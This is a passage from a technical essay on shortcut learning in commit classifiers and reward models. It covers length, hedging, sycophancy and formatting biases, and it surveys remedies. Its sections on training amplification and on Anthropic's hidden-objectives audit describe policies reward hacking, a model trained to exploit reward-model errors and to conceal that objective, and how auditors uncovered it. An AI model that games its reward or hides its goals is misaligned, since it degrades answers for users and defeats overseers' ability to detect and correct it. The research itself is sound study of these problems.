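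Commit classifiers lack this protection because they judge each commit separately, so recognising the project can lower their training loss. Training them on pairs, each with a fix and an ordinary commit from the same project, would cancel out the project's identity too.

A shortcut in a pairwise reward model must therefore involve the response. It may be a feature of the response alone, such as its length, or a relation between the response and the prompt, such as agreement with an opinion the user has expressed.

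The prompt term still matters if developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a large pool of responses as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small reward model on human ratings. One learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between responses to that prompt, and the other learned only the differences. The differences-only version was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were 0.12 points less helpful on a 0-to-4 scale.

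### How much the prompt matters

Pairwise training also lets a reward model ignore the prompt. Each pair of responses usually occurs only once in the data, so a model can reduce its loss by learning which response looks better in general. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a well-regarded reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on data it had trained on. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values.

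This resembles the message swap suggested for commit detectors, but the result is harder to interpret because changing the prompt can change which answer should score higher. If the new prompt asks about tax, two answers about photosynthesis are both useless, and it isn't clear which should score higher. The wrong prompt may also lower both scores by the same amount, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

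When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attached responses to other prompts, the match between a response and its own prompt affected the reward models' scores 4 to 18 times as much as the choice of response did. So these models clearly use the prompt to recognise irrelevant answers, though they may not use it enough to choose between two relevant ones.

*RMGAP* (2026) provides a better test by using prompts that reverse the correct choice. One of its examples has two explanations of armed robbery, one terse and formal, the other long and casual. The first suits a request for a precise legal definition, and the second suits a safety workshop for teenagers. If every response is the best one equally often, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of the comparisons right. Two leading reward models scored 68% and 70%. They must have reversed their ranking correctly for more than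 a third of the pairs, but they still got nearly a third of all comparisons wrong.

### Scoring mathematics without the question

The closest parallel to removing the commit message comes from mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. These models learn from solutions or single steps labelled right or wrong, rather than from preference pairs. A cue in the question alone, such as its difficulty, could therefore help them in training, but it would not affect which of several answers to the same question they choose, because all the answers share it.

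In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues had a language model write several answers to each question and selected the one the reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection with the question removed from the reward model's input or replaced with a different one. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The Skywork models scored 16 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama models scored 8 from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

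| Reward model | Single answer, no choice | Question shown | Question removed | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

For the smaller Skywork model, choosing among 16 answers gained only 2.1 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points. For the Llama models, where choosing helped much more, removing the question reduced the gain by about a quarter. The reward models could still provide most of the gain without the question, but the question was more useful than the small drop in the first row suggests.

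Xu and colleagues also measured how much the scores changed when they altered the question. For the smaller Skywork model, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than removing the question or substituting another, especially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They did not test how altered numbers would affect the choice of answer.

These results are compatible because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. Without the question, a reward model can still check whether the steps follow from one another. When the question is present but its numbers differ from the solution's, the mismatch is evidence of a mistake, and the scores show that the model used it. An input can therefore influence the output even when it is unnecessary, as the premise often did in the language-inference experiments.

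Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess a solution's consistency more than its correctness. Their results from altering the numbers in the question are weak evidence for this. A solution that starts with 12 apples is wrong if the question now says 15, so a lower score would be correct, but the researchers reported only the size of the score changes, not their direction. Judging a solution without the question is also not necessarily a shortcut, since a teacher can often find an arithmetic mistake without seeing the problem. A better test would include a flawless solution to a slightly different problem among the answers, because a reward model that judged only internal consistency would have no basis for rejecting it.

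### Length, style and agreement

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) applies the definition of shortcut learning to reward models. If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer or more agreeable, a reward model can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to responses with those features.

Length was the first of these cues that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between a response's length and its score. Raters had preferred the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers to questions, the reward model predicted 61.5% of the choices correctly. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer responses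 had no advantage, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The original model had apparently learned little besides length, although balancing may also have left too little data to learn from.

Newer reward models can instead be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a major public ranking at the time. For each GSM8K problem, they prepared a correct solution of ordinary length, a wrong solution of about the same length, and a correct solution more than twice as long. A reward model with no length bias should prefer each correct solution to the wrong one equally often. The oldest of the five, based on the language model DeBERTa, chose correctly more often when the correct solution was long. Several newer models chose correctly less often when it was long. Their developers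 had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Hedging also lowered scores. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, although a reader would be better off with the warning.

To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues selected questions for which each reward model gave the correct option the highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

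| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

A reward model that relied only on its original judgement would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI-Llama came closest to 100% when the user was right but agreed with more than half of the wrong suggestions, as we would expect from a strong preference for agreement. By contrast, correct suggestions reduced DeBERTa's accuracy on its selected questions from 100% to 60%. The extra text probably disrupted its scores in general, so its 63% does not measure agreement alone.

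Formatting can have similar effects. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as cues that may affect a reward model's scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from real human choices between pairs of responses. In every pair, the rejected response is at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and has at least as much formatting. A reward model that always scored the longer response higher would get every pair wrong.

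Some cues reflect which language model wrote the response. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. Fein and colleagues measured how scores correlated with how typical each response was of a particular model's writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. A developer who compares two language models using a reward model could therefore give one a small advantage unrelated to quality.

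Like commit messages, these cues are sometimes relevant. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and a good answer agrees with the user when the user is right.

Raters may also prefer agreeable answers even when those answers are wrong. A reward model that learns this preference predicts their labels correctly, so a held-out test that uses those labels would count it as a success. This is similar to the label circularity in the commit data. The GSM8K and agreement tests avoid the problem because their correct answers don't depend on what raters like.

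### How training amplifies a small error

A classifier makes a mistake only when it receives a misleading input, but a model trained on a reward model's scores can learn to produce such inputs itself. Researchers call this model the policy, and they say it is reward hacking when it gets high scores without doing what the developers wanted. The tool-use experiments described earlier tested whether a policy would react to a cue in its prompt. Here the policy learns to put the cue in its own answers.

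Suppose a policy can answer a question in two ways. The plain answer has a quality of 0.8. The other has a quality of 0.7 but contains a cue, such as a very confident tone, for which the reward model adds a bonus of 0.2. The reward model scores the plain answer 0.8 and the confident one 0.9, so it ranks the worse answer higher. This error would barely affect the reward model's accuracy on a test set where such pairs are rare.

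Reinforcement learning usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a number β that sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this objective:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model gives the confident answer 10% of the time, the formula produces these results:

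| | Confident answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.1 | 23% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.05 | 45% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.02 | 94% | 0.89 | 0.71 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the average score rises and the average quality falls, so someone who watched only the scores would think training was going well. Without the bonus, training at β = 0.02 would have reduced the confident answer to less than 0.1% of responses. The damage is limited, because if the confident answer had a quality of only 0.5, it would score 0.7 even with the bonus, and training would make it less common.

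The same thing can happen without training. If a developer samples 16 answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be confident whenever at least one of the 16 is. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

Singhal and colleagues observed this kind of amplification with length. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning increased the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the score increase came from length, they compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, and 27% and 53% remained on the other two datasets.

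They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as simulated raters preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The raters may have favoured longer answers, but choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer responses than the length-trained policy's average of 118 tokens, and a win rate of only 48%. Training for length must therefore have improved something else, perhaps because the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding.

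Lamparth and colleagues point out that developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but the policy writes different responses as it learns from the reward model's scores. A cue that is rare or harmless in the test set can become common in the policy's responses. They showed this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in training runs without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused the shift. The policy apparently raised its score by becoming more confident when longer responses no longer raised it.

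High accuracy on ordinary test pairs is less reassuring for a reward model than for a commit detector. Training a policy reinforces any answer that the reward model scores too highly, so it effectively searches constantly for the reward model's weaknesses.

### Training a model on known reward errors

The formula above can make an answer more common only if the starting model already gives it sometimes. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that exploitation can also spread to errors that training never rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and Python code scores higher if its variable names follow a style that Python programmers normally avoid.

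The researchers continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on machine-written articles, memos and chat logs that described these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with examples and later with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that made those 47 errors. They left the other five out of this second stage.

Reading about the errors had little effect by itself. After the second stage, however, the model also exploited the five held-out errors much more often. One of them concerned poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model began to write such endings although the second stage never rewarded them.

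The researchers also tested errors that the model had never encountered. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like code blocks, and asked a question about a different article. The trained model often put its answer in an unnecessary code block. It did this more often than when the article attributed the preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it wasn't just copying any preference it read about. Before the second stage, this difference was close to zero.

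All of these effects were much weaker in versions of the model trained without the documents. The model had evidently learned a general rule, roughly to do whatever reward models are said to score highly, rather than a list of 47 habits. The documents gave it the information needed to apply that rule. A policy that follows such a rule could exploit a reward model's weakness the first time it read about that weakness.

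The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. The researchers set out to produce the behaviour, and their documents stated the errors far more plainly than most training data would. They found that the second-stage examples helped the model discover the exploits but were not strictly necessary. Still, published papers describe many errors in real reward models, so a future model could learn about them from its training data.

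Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams who did not know how it had been trained to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data. All three discovered the objective by finding the documents about reward-model errors, which made up 0.01% of the general text they received. The fastest team did this with one researcher in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers. This team noticed many odd behaviours but had not found the objective after more than 70 hours of combined work, partly because it could not rule out that the developers had trained each behaviour separately.

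## How to find and remove a shortcut

A search for shortcuts often relies on the training data, as the successful audits of Anthropic's model did. But a cue that predicts the label in that data isn't necessarily a problem, because the model may never have learned to use it, or may use it without performing any worse.

### What each test proves

Four kinds of test give increasingly direct evidence about a model:

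| Test | Applied to a commit detector | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Compare how often "overflow" appears in the messages of fixes and of ordinary commits | The data contain a usable cue |
| Sufficiency | Train a model on messages alone | A model could do well with only this cue |
| Dependence | Change the message, keep the diff, and compare the detector's outputs | This detector uses the cue |
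| Failure | Test the detector on silent fixes with reliable labels | The detector does badly where the cue is missing |

People who use a detector care most about whether it fails, but failure alone doesn't show the cause. A detector may miss silent fixes because it relies on the commit message or because the diffs lack the evidence. Diagnosing shortcut learning therefore requires the last two results together. Attribution methods can help researchers choose which cue to edit, but they aren't a substitute for editing it.

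### Finding cues automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates most of this sequence for text classifiers. It focuses mainly on language inference, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs.

GPT-4o first read small batches of examples without labels and listed surface patterns that the task did not require. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the hypothesis contains a word like "no" or "never". A program could then apply each check to thousands of examples without using a language model again.

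GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code. They measured each rule's link to a label by its odds ratio, the odds of the label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. For negation words and the label "contradiction", the ratio was 2.86. They kept rules whose link was statistically significant and held up in a separate part of the data, then selected the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

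Next they looked at examples where a cue suggested the wrong label, such as a hypothesis that contained "never" but did not contradict the premise. Both models predicted the suggested label unusually often for all ten cues. But sentences with "never" may differ from other sentences in many ways, so this still did not prove that the models used the word.

To confirm a cue, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove it without changing the correct label. They used the original rule to check that the cue was gone, and a second language model judged the new label without seeing the old one. A human reviewer later checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The researchers counted a cue as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the label it suggested by a statistically significant average of more than 3 percentage points.

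They confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect came from word overlap. When the edits left the two sentences with at most two words in common, BERT's probability for "implied" fell by 15 points. Removing negation words lowered its probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

The cue that failed for both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue. They are right about that, but this cue is a poor example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did. The test had only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation, and the researchers estimated that it had about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect. A better example is a cue with an odds ratio of 5.39, which BERT used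 but whose removal had almost no effect on RoBERTa in a test with 78 edited examples.

Several cues often occurred in the same sentence, and GPT-4o's edits removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any single cue.

### Dependence on a legitimate cue

The researchers also tried the method on film reviews, where it should have found no shortcuts. Words such as "superb" had an average odds ratio of around 5, but none of the 13 cues they could test qualified as a shortcut. They explain that sentiment words are what the task measures.

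That explanation doesn't fit their results for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue there, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. The method listed insults as a spurious cue, though they are surely part of what a toxicity classifier should detect. The film reviews may have passed only because each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other words still expressed it. People therefore still have to decide whether a model should depend on the cues that an edit test finds.

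The same choice arises with commit messages. Changing "fix buffer overflow" to "stop writing past the end of the block" tests whether a detector depends on a keyword. A detector that understands English should give the same answer for both messages, even if it ignores the code completely, so a researcher who wants to test for dependence on the message has to replace the whole message rather than reword it.

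Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. In the validation data for its safety questions, responses that refused a request for personal information were always preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. In a set that tests whether answers stay on topic, responses over 300 words were usually rejected. For mathematics, responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 22.7.

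They did not test whether any reward model depends on these cues, so the results show only associations. The refusal cue may also be legitimate, since refusing to reveal personal information is often right. But the associations show a risk in the benchmark, because a reward model that scored refusals higher regardless of the question would do well on some of its safety questions.

### Changing the training data

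The simplest remedy is to withhold the cue. *VFDelta* (2024) describes a detector for silent fixes that reads only code changes, so a misleading commit message can't affect it. The detector also loses the information in accurate messages.

A second remedy keeps the cue but weakens its link to the label by adding examples in which the two don't match. This worked in most of the feature-strength contests and reduced needless refusals in the safety-training experiments. The added examples must be labeled correctly, and for commits the examples needed are silent fixes, which are the hardest to find.

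Cleaner labels can also help. In the later version of their study, Loose and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on code from CVE-confirmed fixes and tested it on confirmed fixes from other projects. The model's strict miss rate was 0.81. Adding fixes without a CVE, most of which fail the strict definition, raised the rate to 0.85. A larger collection raised it to 0.90. Only the largest collection, which added confirmed fixes in other languages, lowered it, to 0.80.

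In that experiment, with the test projects excluded, the largest collection raised F1 only from 0.70 to 0.73. CodeBERT's F1 had risen from 0.41 to 0.62 when its larger training set included many commits from the test projects. The models differ, but the comparison supports the view that familiarity with the projects explained most of CodeBERT's improvement.

A third approach trains on counterfactual pairs, which differ in the evidence that matters and share as much else as possible. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) applies this to vulnerable functions. It groups most of them with their repaired versions, other functions from the same file, or both, and trains a model to rank the vulnerable function highest. Project and file can't help with this ranking because every function in the group shares them. But good pairs are hard to collect. Of 3,554 vulnerable functions, 725 had no verified group, mostly because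 the source lacked the repaired code.

### Reweighting groups

The next remedies change how much each example counts in training, without changing the examples themselves. They first sort the training data into groups, one for each combination of cue and label. Waterbirds, a standard test of these methods, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses little average accuracy.

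Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called Group DRO. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g (average loss of model θ on group g)

This often changes nothing by itself. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, so no group has any loss left to reduce. The network still does badly on new examples from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation to stop the network fitting the training data perfectly. They used a large penalty on the network's weights for the image tasks and stopped training early for language inference. The table gives test accuracy as average / worst group, in per cent.

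| Dataset | Misleading cue | Standard training | Group DRO | Group DRO with strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| MultiNLI (language inference) | Negation words | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Performance improves a lot for the worst group and barely drops on average. The main drawback is that someone must know the cue in advance and label it on every training example.

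### Retraining only the last layer

Another method needs those marks on only a small set of examples. The last layer of a classifier weights the features that the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether networks prone to shortcuts lack the right features or just give them too little weight.

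Researchers trained a network on Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds always matched the bird. On test pictures with mixed backgrounds, its accuracy for the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, that accuracy rose to 94%, almost as high as for a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helped it recognise the birds, though the researchers found similar results on other data without pretraining.

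Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. This can take minutes on one graphics processor, but it fails if the useful features never reach the last layer. In an experiment like one by Shah and colleagues, they used pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck. They could recover the harder feature, the vehicle, well if even 1% of the training examples broke the link between digit and label, but much less well if none did. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. They got better results by retraining on features from all layers.

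UNMASK needs no human group labels, because its rules sort the examples. On CivilComments, the groups combine toxicity with mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim or Black. The rules recovered six of the eight without access to the identity labels. Retraining the last layer with the automatic groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. The published figure for BERT with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%, so the automatic groups did about as well. BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

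In language inference, the same retraining cut BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. The method that worked best there multiplies the main model's probabilities during training by those of a small model that is given only the cues. When the small model already predicts the right label, the main model gains little by predicting it too, so it learns mostly from examples whose labels the cues don't predict.

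The researchers measured the benefit on HANS, a test in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Always answering "implied" would score 50%, so BERT was barely above that before the repair. Even afterward, BERT was right on only 19% of the misleading examples in which the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise.

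### Reducing a reward model's sensitivity

Training data for reward models seldom has group labels, and the cues, such as length, often vary by degree. Two recent methods instead change the training loss according to how cues affect each pair of responses.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make edited versions of each preferred response, using rules that neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but keep the content. During training, they check how far each edit changes the response's lead over the rejected one. With m for the original lead and m′ for the lead after an edit, an example's sensitivity and weight are:

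s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the preference)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1.5 points above the other, and 0.9 points above it once the preferred response's bold text and bullet points are removed. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.6, so this example counts 0.4 times as much in training as one whose lead doesn't change.

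The timing of the check was crucial. When the researchers computed the weights once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark, compared with 69.0% without reweighting. When they updated the weights throughout training, it scored 73.1%. Giving some examples less weight is therefore not enough by itself to produce the gain.

PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, requires a list of cues in advance. It measures length and variety of vocabulary directly and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy. The loss for each pair is:

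−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − λ₁K)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and K is close to 1 when their cues are similar and close to 0 when they differ. If r₁ − r₂ is 1 and λ₁ is 0.1, the loss is 0.31 for a pair with very different cues and 0.34 for a pair with matching ones. Training therefore gives slightly more weight to pairs whose cues can't explain the preference. A second penalty grows with the squared correlation between the scores and each cue across a batch of responses.

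PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, an older benchmark, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. This may not be ideal, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The list of rated qualities also includes helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

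RM-Bench more directly measures how much a reward model still relies on style. In its easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the wrong response does. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 50.0 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 | 73.1% |
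| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 40.5 | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 36.0 | 74.2% |
| PRISM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 90.6% | 46.9% | 43.7 | 71.0% |

DynaCF narrows the gap but leaves most of it, and the smaller model only reaches chance on the hard comparisons. PRISM's gap is surprisingly wide for a model whose scores don't follow length. The elaborate responses in RM-Bench also have more formatting, which Ye and colleagues don't mention penalising, so formatting may account for part of PRISM's gap. DynaCF is also limited because it edits only the preferred response and leaves examples that its rules can't edit at full weight.

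### Remedies for a commit detector

None of these remedies seems to have a published test on a full-commit detector, but their likely effects follow from how they work:

| Remedy | Application to commits | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the cue | Train on diffs alone | Loses honest messages |
| Break the correlation | Add silent fixes, and ordinary commits with alarming messages | Needs labels that don't depend on messages |
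| Counterfactual pairs | Show each diff with its own message and with a swapped one, under the same label | Swapped messages may look odd |
| Group DRO | Group commits by alarming or plain message and by label, and train for the worst group | Needs a group for every commit, and strong regularisation |
| Last-layer retraining | Refit the last layer on a small balanced set | Works only if the model has already learned useful code features |
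| Sensitivity weighting | Give less weight to commits whose score changes when the message does | Extra computation throughout training |

Last-layer retraining would be a good first experiment because it takes little compute and is informative. If it helped with silent fixes, the full-commit model must have learned something useful about code but given it too little weight.

Group DRO would be riskier because it gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. That group would probably be commits with plain messages that the dataset labels as fixes. Some of these are real silent fixes, but many may be labelling errors like those in the expert audit, and the extra weight would push the model to fit those errors too.

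All of these remedies can make a detector rely more on the diff, but they can't add information to it. Suppose a test set has 100 silent fixes and 100 ordinary commits. In 50 of each, the programmer adds the same check for an empty pointer, and only code in another file reveals whether an attacker could have caused the problem. Even a detector that gets all the other commits right can't tell these 100 apart. If it flags them all, it gets every fix right but only half of the ordinary commits. If it flags none, it gets every ordinary commit right but only half of the fixes. Its best possible accuracy on the worse-off group is 75%, which it reaches by flagging half of the 100 at random. Reweighting, pairing and penalties can't raise that limit, but showing the detector the other file could.

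When the evidence needed to recognize a fix is outside the diff, Loose and colleagues suggest retrieving related code, training a model on a single project, or using an agent that looks up what it needs.

### When another cue takes over

Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites Li et al., who found that reducing a model's use of one shortcut increased its dependence on others. Similarly, a penalty on length made a policy overconfident. The commit detectors may be another example, because the models trained without messages seem to have learned the habits of particular projects.

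We should expect this if training rewards any rule that predicts the labels. Once the best cue is gone, the next best may be another shortcut, especially when the intended evidence is hard to read or missing. A researcher who removes a cue should therefore repeat the search on the new model. UNMASK could do part of this, for roughly ten dollars in language-model fees per run on a task like language inference. But it finds only cues that fit in a line of code, such as a particular word or a length limit, and would probably miss a project's coding style. Testing on unfamiliar projects can expose reliance on coding style even if nobody can write a rule that describes the style.
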